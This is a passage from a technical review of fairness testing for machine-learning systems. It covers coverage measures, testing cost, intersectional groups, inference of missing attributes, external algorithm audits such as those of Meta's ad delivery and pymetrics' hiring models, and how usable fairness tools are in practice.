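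1. Set the minimum income to €30,000.
2. If the applicant is a woman, raise the minimum to €35,000.
3. Approve the loan if the applicant earns at least the minimum.

A single test with a woman who earns €50,000 executes every line. If the tester adds a man with the same income, the two tests also cover both outcomes of the condition in line 2, yet the program approves both applicants. Only a man and a woman with the same income between €30,000 and €35,000 would reveal that the program treats them differently.

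For a neural network, line coverage says almost nothing, because the decision rule lies in the network's numerical weights and nearly every input runs the same lines of code. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage:

Neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but only one exceeds 0.75, which gives 17% for the same test.

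Neuron coverage depends on a model's response to each input separately, whereas discrimination is a difference between its responses to two inputs. Applications from men alone could activate every neuron. A man's and a woman's applications could also activate the same neurons to different degrees and lead to different decisions.

Neuron coverage has problems even outside fairness testing. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks and checked whether sets with higher coverage were better at making the networks fail. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. The study tested image recognition and steering, so its results don't settle whether neuron coverage helps to find discrimination.

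#### Measures designed for fairness

Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no research had addressed test adequacy for fairness, and Soremekun and colleagues found little or none. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, had already proposed five measures as part of DeepFAIT, a tool for testing systems that analyse faces. Chen and colleagues' survey includes DeepFAIT as a method for finding the neurons involved in unfair decisions. The tool works in four steps:

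1. A generative network changes the apparent race or gender of each face to produce pairs of images.
2. DeepFAIT measures how much each neuron's output differs within a pair. It selects neurons for which these differences depend significantly on whether the two images get the same prediction.
3. It compares the selected neurons' outputs within each pair. Three of the measures describe the similarity of a whole layer's response, and the other two describe the distance between single neurons' outputs.
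4. It divides the range of each measure into 1,000 equal intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one pair.

In one test for gender, 10,000 pairs without discrimination covered 61% of the intervals on one similarity measure. Adding 10,000 generated discriminatory pairs raised coverage to 87%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues take such increases as evidence that the measures can identify discrimination. But adding pairs of any kind can never lower coverage, and the comparison had no control that added 10,000 non-discriminatory pairs instead.

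They also made 40 altered versions of a network and calculated coverage for each from 10,000 non-discriminatory pairs. Fairer versions had higher coverage on the three layer measures, with correlations of at least 0.85, and lower coverage on the two neuron measures, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.90. These strong correlations are across different models, but an adequacy measure needs to show which of two test sets is more likely to find discrimination in the same model.

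In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets, using five general adequacy measures to guide the search, and recorded the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory. The share generally rose with neuron coverage and with surprise adequacy, which measures how much a test's neuron activity differs from activity on the training data. Two measures that focus on unusually high or low neuron outputs tended to mislead the search. *An Empirical Study on Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Fairness and Neuron Coverage Criteria* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined a smaller set of measures, and Du and Chen report that its results partly agree with their own.

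The relationship also depended on how engineers had built the model. When Du and Chen varied the hyper-parameters, most of the correlations were weak. When they varied the bias in the training data, the correlations were often moderate or strong, but some were positive and others negative. Of the 53 papers they reviewed, 41 had evaluated generators under only one assumption about hyper-parameters, selection bias and label bias, so their rankings of generators may not hold for a badly tuned model or one trained on biased data.

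The gap in measuring test adequacy is therefore narrower than when Chen and colleagues described it, but engineers still have no score that shows when further searching would be pointless. Researchers have proposed measures and tested some of them, but the share of discriminatory inputs is a poor guide to how many separate faults the tests have found.

Random tests allow a more limited answer. If about 3,000 applicants drawn at random from a population produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of that population would. A directed search doesn't support the same conclusion.

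### Test cost

Fairness testing can require engineers to retrain models, repeat predictions and generate large amounts of data. The number of runs grows especially fast with language models. The audit of career advice by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues needed 240 answers per model, and repeating each prompt 100 times to allow for random variation would require 24,000 answers per model.

Software engineers reduce the effort of testing in three main ways. Test selection means running only the tests that matter for the current purpose, such as those that a change to the program might affect. Prioritisation means starting with the tests most likely to fail, and minimisation means removing tests that duplicate others.

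Galhotra and colleagues designed Themis in 2017 to generate efficient test suites, partly by skipping combinations of fields whose result it could already infer. Chen and colleagues therefore overstated the gap when they reported finding no research dedicated to reducing the effort of fairness testing. DeepFAIT also has a selection method, which divides the range of a similarity measure into equal sections and picks the same number of pairs from each. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues used it to choose examples for retraining, so it reduces the effort of repairing a model more than the effort of testing it.

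#### Choosing what to run first

*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* prioritises metamorphic relations. For each relation, the method compares the original prompts with the altered ones on six measures, including their words, meaning, sentiment and tone. It adds up the scores and runs the relations with the largest differences first. This order improved the fault detection rate by 22% over a random order and shortened the time to the first failure by 15%. It came within 5% of an order based on known faults, information a tester would not have in advance.

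Some of the gain may be false alarms, because prompts that differ more should often get different answers. One example pairs "The teacher explained the concept clearly" with "The engineer explained the idea effectively". The sentences differ in much more than a protected attribute, so a different response need not be unfair. To show that the order saves useful work, the researchers would need to count only failures that people judged unfair.

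*FairTest* (2026), unrelated to the older tool of the same name, prioritises tests for systems in which several software agents learn to act together. It scores 7,500 candidate tests on observed fairness, predicted fairness and the agents' uncertainty about what to do, then keeps the best 1,500 for further search. With equal budgets, it found more fairness failures than every competing method in all six configurations tested. The best share to keep varied between environments, so engineers can't assume that 20% will be best for theirs.

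The budget also doesn't count all the runs, because the tool has to run all 7,500 candidates before it can score them. Its fairness index describes how evenly the agents share a benefit, not whether a bank treats women and men alike. These two studies show that researchers have begun to address the effort that testing takes, but neither gives a bank a tested way to shorten a fairness test of its loan model.

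### Combined attributes

Suppose a bank wants to compare approval rates by sex, ethnicity, age and disability together. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 groups, so a dataset of 1,000 people has only 12.5 per group on average. By the formula that Themis uses, an approval rate near one half in a group of that size has a standard error of √(0.25 / 12.5), or about 0.14, and a 95% margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require 100 people in every group, which means 8,000 in total if the groups are the same size and more if they differ, as they usually do.

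Testing one attribute at a time avoids the problem but can miss discrimination completely. If a bank approves 60% of white men and of non-white women, but 40% of white women and of non-white men, and the four groups are equal in size, then men, women, white people and non-white people all have a 50% approval rate.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, use a measure that would catch this:

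Intersectional statistical parity difference = highest group approval rate − lowest group approval rate

In their example, the rates are 50% for white men, 40% for non-white men, 30% for white women and 20% for non-white women, so the highest and lowest rates differ by 30 percentage points. If the four groups were equal in size, the gap would be only 20 points between men and women and 10 points between white and non-white people.

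The measure works badly with many small groups because it uses only the two most extreme results. If a model had a 50% chance of approving each person, 80 groups of 12 or 13 people would typically still show a gap of about 65 percentage points between the highest and lowest approval rates. A tester should therefore compare the observed gap with what chance would produce, for instance with a permutation test.

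#### Three ways to search the groups

FairVis, by Cabrera and colleagues, groups similar records in the training data so that the tester does not have to list every combination of attributes. Chen and colleagues write that the tool calculates fairness measures for the resulting subgroups and displays them in order. This helps a person find groups that deserve attention, but it does not add data. Small groups may appear near the top of the list because they often have extreme scores by chance.

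TestSGD searches a neural network for rules that divide inputs into two groups with different outcomes, such as disabled women over 60 and everyone else. It estimates the difference by generating sample inputs, so it can test far more cases from a rare group than the original data contain. With 1,000 inputs in a group, the standard error of an outcome rate near one half is about 0.016. That precision applies to the generated inputs, so a bank would still need to know whether they resemble real applicants.

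Combinatorial testing aims to cover combinations of field values with few tests. A t-way test set includes every combination of values for every set of t fields at least once. For the 80 groups, 20 records can include every pair of values, such as every ethnicity with every age band, and 40 can include every combination of three. The reduction is much larger with more fields. Thirteen yes-or-no fields have 8,192 combinations, but seven records can include every pair of values.

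Patel and colleagues built such test sets from a description of the training data, with logical constraints on which values can occur together. They then changed the protected attributes in each record to look for discriminatory instances. The approach suits causal fairness because a single pair of records can show a violation, but a group's approval rate can't be measured from one record. A two-way set may also miss a fault that affects only older disabled women, since that fault requires three values together.

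#### What the surveys and later studies found

Soremekun and colleagues found that most methods handle one attribute at a time and very few consider combinations. Few deal with attributes that don't fit two categories, such as non-binary gender. Chen and colleagues cite only three papers on the combined effects of several attributes, including those on FairVis and TestSGD. They compare the difficulty of handling combinations to a concern that an American judge, Harris Wangelin, raised in 1976 about creating new protected groups. Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

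Later work has concentrated on repairing unfair models. Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested 11 methods for improving fairness on five datasets with four types of model. Improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for an attribute that had not been considered in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. An engineer who changes a model to make it fairer by sex should therefore test it again for race and age.

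Considering two attributes together reduced accuracy hardly any more than considering one. It had about twice the effect on the F1-score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds. The researchers conclude that reporting accuracy alone can hide how much a repair harms predictive performance. In 18.4% of cases on average, the methods reduced both intersectional fairness and predictive performance.

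d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, present a method that searches for fairer settings while also switching protected attributes in part of the training data. They report better results than the leading earlier method for intersectional bias. But the switch assumes that each attribute has only two values, and the 2023 study used two attributes per dataset. With two values each, these make four groups, so neither study addresses the shortage of data that arises with 80.

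### Missing attributes

Many organisations cannot compare groups because they don't record the attributes that define them. Chen and colleagues explain that collecting these attributes may be unnecessary, unwelcome or illegal, and they cite privacy laws in the European Union and California. People may also withhold the information or answer falsely.

Testers can run some tests without data on a protected attribute such as sex. If the model has a sex field, they can change it in invented records. If applicants give their names, testers can change those, as researchers do in correspondence studies. But a model that receives neither may still refuse women more often than men, and measuring that gap requires knowing which applicants are women.

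#### Inferring the attribute

Testers can try to infer someone's group from a name, an address or both. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 1% of the country's minority population and 3% of everyone else. If surname and district are unrelated within each group, the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is

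(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.03) = 1/3

The address has reduced the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority from 60% to 33%, so if the tester now labels the applicant as a member of the majority, the label has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

Errors in inferring which group people belong to bias the measured gap. Suppose a bank approves 60% of 500 people in group A and 40% of 500 in group B, a true gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the inference is right for 80% of each group and that its errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions.

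| Inferred group | Really in A | Really in B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 280 | 56% |
| B | 100 | 400 | 220 | 44% |

The measured gap is only 12 points because each inferred group contains people from the other. The measured gap shrinks further when one group is much smaller. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, and the same approval rates and accuracy, most people labelled B would belong to A, and the measured gap would be less than six points. A tester who knows the error rates can correct for this, but those rates may differ between the bank's applicants and the people used to develop the inference method.

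Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the inference labels everyone in group A correctly but mislabels 100 of the 200 approved members of group B as members of A, perhaps because they live in richer districts. The apparent approval rates are 67% for A and 25% for B, a gap of about 42 points instead of 20. No simple correction works unless the tester knows how the errors relate to the decisions.

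#### The privacy objection

More accurate inference would reduce the bias but intrude more on applicants, who may have chosen not to reveal their ethnicity or religion. Chen and colleagues warn that a model built to infer such attributes for testing may later have wider uses with unintended consequences. A bank could use the model's predictions to target advertising or to discriminate directly.

A less intrusive option is to ask a random sample of applicants to voluntarily state their group, and to keep the answers from the people who make lending decisions. With 200 respondents in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error for a difference in approval rates near 50% is about ten percentage points. That is enough to detect a gap of 20 points if the people who answer are similar to those who don't.

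## How deployed systems are audited from outside

A bank can ask its applicants which groups they belong to, but outsiders usually can't, and they can't see the bank's model or other applicants' results. Algorithm audits are attempts to test systems in use without this access. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a systematic review, defines an audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior".

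In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting field experiments on landlords and employers to internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, an airline reservation system owned by American Airlines. Travel agents noticed that it often listed an American flight first, even when the flight was much longer and more expensive than others. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Today's platforms generally treat their algorithms as trade secrets, so outsiders have to infer what those algorithms do.

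A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, and no single landlord affects the result much. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, because a single search engine may handle nearly all of a country's searches. That company can also be a powerful opponent.

### The main designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs, which differ in the access they need and in what they can show about cause.

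| Design | Access needed | Evidence about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The program, ideally with its data | Can reveal a rule that uses a protected attribute, but often not the rule's effect |
| Questioning users | Willing users | Shows differences between groups, but not their cause |
| Scraping | Public pages or a programming interface | Shows cause only if the researcher changes one feature of a query |
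| Fictitious accounts | Permission or ability to open accounts | Shows the effect of whatever the accounts signal |
| Crowdsourcing | Paid or volunteer testers | Shows cause if the researcher assigns tasks at random |

Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading a system's code would reveal much about whether it discriminates. Large teams write these programs, and the code is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate. The results also depend on the data. Part of Reddit's ranking code is public, and expert programmers have openly disagreed about what it does. Publishing code can also help spammers, so one proposal is for companies to deposit it with trusted experts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) applies code review to a social network.

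Researchers can ask users what a platform showed them, or record it automatically. The Markup, a news organisation, recruited a panel whose custom browsers tracked their Facebook and YouTube accounts. These methods do not disturb the platform, but if poorer users get worse search results, the reason may be what they searched for. Users also misremember what they saw, and many don't want to discuss their health or income.

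In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries and saves the results. Sandvig and colleagues say that this can't establish cause because it involves no manipulation. That seems too strict, because a researcher can repeat a query, change only the name, and test whether the name affects the results. Sweeney (2013) searched Google for 2,184 names and found that ads suggesting an arrest tended to appear with names associated with Black people, but she could not tell from the search results alone whether the advertisers or Google's software had caused the pattern.

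Fictitious accounts, or "sock puppets", come closest to a correspondence study. Asplund and colleagues (2020) found that accounts imitating white users saw more housing ads, while those imitating African American users saw more ads for predatory rent-to-own programmes. If such accounts signal race through the pages they visit, the platform may be responding to the pages rather than to race. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) addresses this with AI agents whose behaviour researchers can hold constant while changing the user's attributes. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) adds that scripted accounts don't behave like real people and that current audits are hard to replicate.

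Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, partly for legal reasons. In 2014, they thought a program that scraped a site or posed as a user might violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a person paid to do the same thing probably would not. How well crowdsourcing identifies causes depends on what the testers do. If they only hand over their usual results, it has the same weakness as questioning users.

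#### Buying advertisements

Later researchers added a design in which they use a platform's own services to place pairs of ads with the same targeting and compare who sees them. If one ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the advertiser's targeting can't be the reason, so the platform's algorithm must have treated the two ads differently.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design to test a remedy. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to adjust its delivery of housing ads so that the demographic mix of people who see an ad is closer to that of the people eligible to see it. The researchers ran the same ads with and without the adjustment. They found that it reduced the demographic differences but raised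 the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

A platform can get stronger evidence by randomly assigning its users to different versions of an algorithm. But such experiments are rare, and the platform decides whether to run them.

### What the surveys found

Bandy screened about 500 papers and reviewed 62 audits, sorting them by the behaviour they looked for:

- discrimination against people (21 audits);
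- distortion, such as politically slanted search results (29);
- exploitation of personal information or other people's content (5);
- misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications (7).

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) applies the same four categories to 176 audits published up to the end of 2024. It covers only audits of systems that ordinary people can use directly, which excludes, for example, face recognition used by the police.

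| Method | Bandy, 62 audits | Urman and colleagues, 176 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping without a user profile | 30 | 87 |
| Fictitious accounts or other simulated users | 12 | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 32 |
| Using the platform's own services, such as buying ads | 3 | 10 |
| Code review | 4 | 1 |
| Experiments run by the platform | No category | 3 |

The columns add up to more than the number of audits because some audits used several methods. The categories also match only roughly. For example, Bandy counts LinkedIn's study of its own job-candidate search as a code audit, while Urman and colleagues count it as an experiment run by the platform.

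More than half of the discrimination audits Bandy reviewed (11 of 21) used scraping. One of the best-known audits, by Buolamwini, tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. One system misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have shown smaller gaps. Bandy therefore asked for more audits of intersectional groups, and also for more code reviews, replication and attention to Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn.

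The newer review, by Urman and colleagues, suggests that progress has been uneven. They found 14 audits of Twitter and five of TikTok, but only two of LinkedIn. Only one audit reviewed code, partly because their review had a narrower scope. Of the 176 audits, 46 examined any group attribute. Of the 38 that considered gender, 32 treated it as binary and 12 considered no other attribute. Audits of distortion have made up more than two-thirds of the total every year since 2018, so the field's rapid growth has contributed less to the study of discrimination than the totals suggest.

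Urman and colleagues also report a strong geographical bias. The United States features in 100 audits and Germany in 24, the second-highest number. Three-quarters of the audits used English, five used Chinese and none used Hindi. The same algorithm can produce different results in another language because it has different material to choose from, so the findings of an audit of English search results can't be assumed to hold for other languages.

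Neither review has a category for loan decisions or for screening job applicants. An outsider can send a search engine thousands of queries but can't easily apply for thousands of loans. The surveys therefore cover most thoroughly the systems that are easiest to reach, which are not necessarily those that do the most harm. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) also concentrate on online content in their overview, *Auditing Algorithms*. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of system integration audits, includes work on recruitment and clinical AI.

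### An audit of hiring software

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) gained access to a kind of system that outsiders can seldom test. The company pymetrics screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 meant "recommend". The researchers treat all other applicants as rejected because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

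The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the records but had no power to edit or veto the research. Sandvig and colleagues had left out designs that rely on a company's cooperation, because they expected companies to resist.

For each position, Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact against a racial group if its recommendation rate failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. For significance, the size of the following number had to be at least 1.96:

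z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is that group's recommendation rate, s₂ is the most successful group's rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the recommendation rate for both groups combined. With rates of 40% and 60%, the absolute value of z is 2.8 with 100 people in each group but only 1.5 with 30, so the test can miss real differences when a position has few applicants.

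| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

When the researchers combined all positions, every group passed the four-fifths rule. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had also combined positions and reached the same conclusion. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, even after the correction. These positions were popular and received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.7%.

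Combining results from different jobs can hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job recommends 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The model for the second job recommends half of each group. Across both jobs, 65% of white and 55% of Black applicants are recommended, and the ratio of 0.85 passes. US guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, so the separate results are the relevant ones.

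The effect is notable because the games contain no overt information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. However, the audit observed real applicants without changing anything about them, so it shows unequal results but not their cause. It also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which would matter to an employer trying to justify them. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and they may differ from those who did not.

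### What audits lost from the earlier tradition

In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) argue that algorithm auditors should learn from the history of auditing people for discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Residents sometimes collected the data themselves, and community groups discussed the results with the organisations they had tested. Later researchers turned to correspondence studies, which need no testers, to get tighter statistical control and larger samples. In doing so, they lost much of the contact with the people who faced discrimination.

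Audits can miss discrimination that occurs later in a process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Considerable further discrimination occurred after the invitation to interview. An audit of an algorithm can have the same fault if it ignores what people do with the output. For example, Amazon recommended that police use a confidence threshold of 99% with its face recognition software, but the default was 80%. An audit at 99% would not have tested the software as many customers probably used it.

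This criticism partly applies to the pymetrics audit. It covers only recommendations, so it can't show whom employers hired. But it follows the same people across employers, which correspondence studies can't do for real applicants. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than would be expected by chance. To reduce the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, applicants would need to submit 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Vecchione and colleagues say audits of single decisions miss this kind of repeated rejection.

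Many algorithm audits compare groups without holding other characteristics constant, so critics can attribute a gap to those characteristics. Strict control, such as changing only the name on a form, can miss the many other ways race and sex affect a person. Recent audits use both approaches. Imana and colleagues controlled the ads they compared, while Bommasani and colleagues studied applicants as they were.

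Audits without such control need to describe their population carefully, because a model that treats groups equally in its training data may not do so among later applicants. Vecchione and colleagues criticise an audit that found no bias at HireVue, another hiring company, but gave no details of the data used. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that an auditor who doesn't know a platform's population can get a biased estimate from queries alone. Themis has this problem when it samples possible applicants instead of actual ones.

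Algorithm audits can name the system they test, which gives them an advantage over many correspondence studies. A researcher who sends one CV to each employer can estimate discrimination across a market but can't identify the employers responsible. Even after an algorithm audit, though, affected people may not know whose system to challenge. The pymetrics researchers named the vendor, but non-disclosure agreements protect company information, and the results are given by type of occupation, so a rejected applicant can't use them to work out which employer's model to challenge.

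The argument is strongest on the loss of community involvement. University researchers led both the pymetrics and the Meta audits, and the applicants in the pymetrics data had no role in collecting it. The Meta audit is more open, because any advertiser could repeat it and the data are public. Users have also started audits. In 2020 they posted photographs showing that Twitter's automatic cropping tended to favour white faces, and Twitter changed how it displayed images. User audits can expose a problem quickly but provide weaker evidence. In 2019, a man reported that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and others described similar cases. A state investigation later cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

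Audits have kept their link to reform better than their link to communities. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes outside audits of an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. DUO provided data and documents, the audits revealed a discriminatory effect, and affected students obtained redress.

### Audits and testing after release

Software engineering surveys report little research on testing after release. Algorithm audits fill part of this gap because they examine systems in use. The pymetrics case shows why this matters. In a study funded by pymetrics, researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A later audit found adverse impact in many deployed models, although the seven may not have been among them.

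But most audits test whether a system discriminated during a certain period, while runtime monitoring checks whether it still meets its requirement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that most audits are still one-off evaluations. The pymetrics data end in 2022, more than three years before the results appeared, so they can't show how the company's current models behave.

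*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) reports that audits of very large platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act cover a year instead of a single moment. It warns that auditors may have too much evidence to review in the time available. A yearly report also comes too late for people affected in the first months of a fault.

A bank that monitors its own model can react much sooner than an outside auditor, who rarely has a comparable flow of decisions to check. Suppose the bank decides on 500 applications from women and 500 from men each week, and approves about half. The 95% margin of error for the weekly gap is about six percentage points, so a sudden gap of ten points would probably show up within a week or two. The bank would also have to allow for two or three false alarms a year.

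Meta's settlement comes closer to continuous monitoring. Every four months, Meta reports on its housing ads to an outside reviewer, which Meta proposed and pays and the Department of Justice had to accept. The main measure, called variance, is

½ Σ |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of the ad's impressions|

An impression is one showing of an ad. Eligible impressions are all the showings of ads to eligible users in the previous 30 days. If men account for 50% of eligible impressions and 40% of the ad's impressions, and women account for the rest, the variance is 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance by gender of no more than 10%.

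Imana and colleagues point out that this calculation counts impressions rather than people. Suppose 600 women and 400 men each see an ad once, and the target is an equal split. Meta could meet the target by showing the ad again to 200 of those men, without reaching anyone new. The gender calculation also leaves out users whose gender is unknown. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses this kind of gap in work on correcting ad delivery.

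The reviewer recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies but has no access to the underlying data, so regular checks are not necessarily independent. Imana and colleagues suggest that auditors also run their own test ads.

When organisations use another company's language model, the provider may change it without their involvement. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that earlier audit evidence expires with each change. It recommends that organisations use a fixed version where possible, record which model answered each request, and test again when they are notified of a replacement. They should also keep the prompts and scoring rules, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. An outside auditor could use these steps only if the organisation shared its records.

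## Whether practitioners can use the tools

Chen and colleagues list 41 open-source tools for fairness testing. Going by the listed descriptions, 27 work mainly on tabular data, nine on language, three on images and one on speech, while FairTest is for machine learning in general. Thirty test only the trained model. Chen and colleagues compiled the list partly in response to Lee and Singh, who found that practitioners find such tools hard to learn and have little guidance on which to adopt.

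### Installing the tools

Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried to install and use all 41 tools. A tool passed if they could install it and work out how to use it within two hours, with help from the related research paper if necessary. They set this limit to imitate a professional tester looking for a tool for a project. They excluded tools with broken links, outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages or inadequate instructions. Two researchers assessed every tool independently.

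Only five tools passed:

| Tool | Purpose | Updates | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTDD | Finds and removes biased input fields | None since 2022 | Poor instructions; handles one protected attribute at a time |
| Fairea | Compares methods for reducing bias | None since 2021 | Accepts data only from a specific folder |
| scikit-fairness | Measures and reduces bias | Regular | Users have to write their own program around it |
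| FairRepair | Repairs decision trees and random forests | None since 2022 | Slow on large datasets |
| RULER | Generates test inputs and retrains neural networks | None since 2022 | Slow; poor instructions |

All five tools require some knowledge of Python and machine learning. Four work mainly with standard research datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, so a bank would have to adapt them to its own records. Nguyen and colleagues rated scikit-fairness the best, but found that none of the five helps a professional tester design and run test cases.

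The best-known generators, including Themis, Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG, are not among the five. Their absence matters more for advanced tests than for the simplest ones, because an engineer who can program could write the two-run loan test in a few lines but would need far longer to rebuild a gradient-based search.

The result also depends heavily on the two-hour limit, so it shows how far a newcomer would get in an afternoon, not that only five tools work. A bank might reasonably spend several days setting up a tool that it will use for years. Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many of the 36 failures had each cause, so some tools may have needed only a small fix. The absence of AIF360, IBM's toolkit, is puzzling because they list it among the packages they installed to run LTDD.

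### How one company tests for fairness

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in the summer of 2024: nine data scientists, four testers, four designers, three programmers, a researcher and a manager. The interviewees worked on four projects: a translator from sign language to Portuguese text, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition.

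The teams looked for bias, mostly with improvised methods. They tested and adjusted their models repeatedly, often using feedback from users. They altered images, for example by changing people's shirts, positions or hands, and generated artificial data where they had too few real examples. They also calculated measures such as accuracy and used A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system, to look for bias against particular users.

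Some of this work would not reveal a fairness bug. Accuracy shows differences between groups only if the team calculates it for each group separately. Some interviewees checked whether a model performed well on unfamiliar data, which is relevant to fairness only if it performs worse for some people than for others. Other checks were closer to fairness testing, such as trying a system on people with different skin tones or reduced mobility, or checking whether the training data represented different groups.

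De Souza Santos and colleagues identify five obstacles:

- too little data, especially on underrepresented groups;
- too little time, with one interviewee describing "great pressure to deliver quick results";
- a lack of suitable tools and clear measures;
- teams with too little diversity or knowledge of fairness;
- models whose behaviour the team could not explain or predict.

Making the tools easier to use would solve only part of the problem. A team with no recordings of older signers can't test how well its sign-language translator works for them, even if the testing tool is easy to install. Data scientists and programmers also made most of the decisions about fairness testing, with little involvement from professional testers, so a tool designed for testers might not reach the people doing the work.

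The evidence comes from interviews of 15 to 25 minutes at a single company. The researchers used GPT-4 Omni, a language model, to extract relevant passages from the transcripts, then checked a random 20% of the extracts against the originals. That check can catch invented quotations but not relevant passages that the model missed. The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it can't show how common they are across the industry.

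### How ready the research is for industry

Nepomuceno and Petrillo assessed the same problem from published papers, rating 95 studies by technology readiness level. This scale, from the European Commission's Horizon 2020 research programme, runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has been shown to work in real operation.

| Readiness | Levels | Typical stage | Studies |
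|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3–5 | Proof of concept or early validation | 50 |
| Medium | 6–7 | Demonstration in a realistic setting | 26 |
| High | 8–9 | Complete system, or one proven in operation | 11 |

These figures add up to 87, and the paper does not account for the other eight of the 95 studies. Academics alone wrote 82 of the studies, and academics and company employees wrote the other 13 together. Fifty-five of the solutions were openly available.

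Nepomuceno and Petrillo don't explain how they assigned readiness levels to the papers, so another reader might rate the same study differently. For instance, 48 of the studies use the Adult data, and the scale doesn't specify whether an experiment on old census records counts as a realistic setting.

A paper also describes a tool as it was at publication. The developers may have improved the tool since, as with scikit-fairness, or stopped maintaining it, as with the other four tools that Nguyen and colleagues managed to run. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it misses tools that companies built for themselves and never described in such papers. The authorship figures are easier to verify, but a tool written by academics may still have industrial users. The ratings support the claim that most published research stops well short of industrial use, but they are a poor measure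 of what companies do.

### A catalogue of practices

Practitioners also need to know when to use a tool and what else to do. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) tried to cover both in *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*. They extracted 414 possible practices from 135 studies, merged those that overlapped, and arranged the remaining 28 by stage of development.

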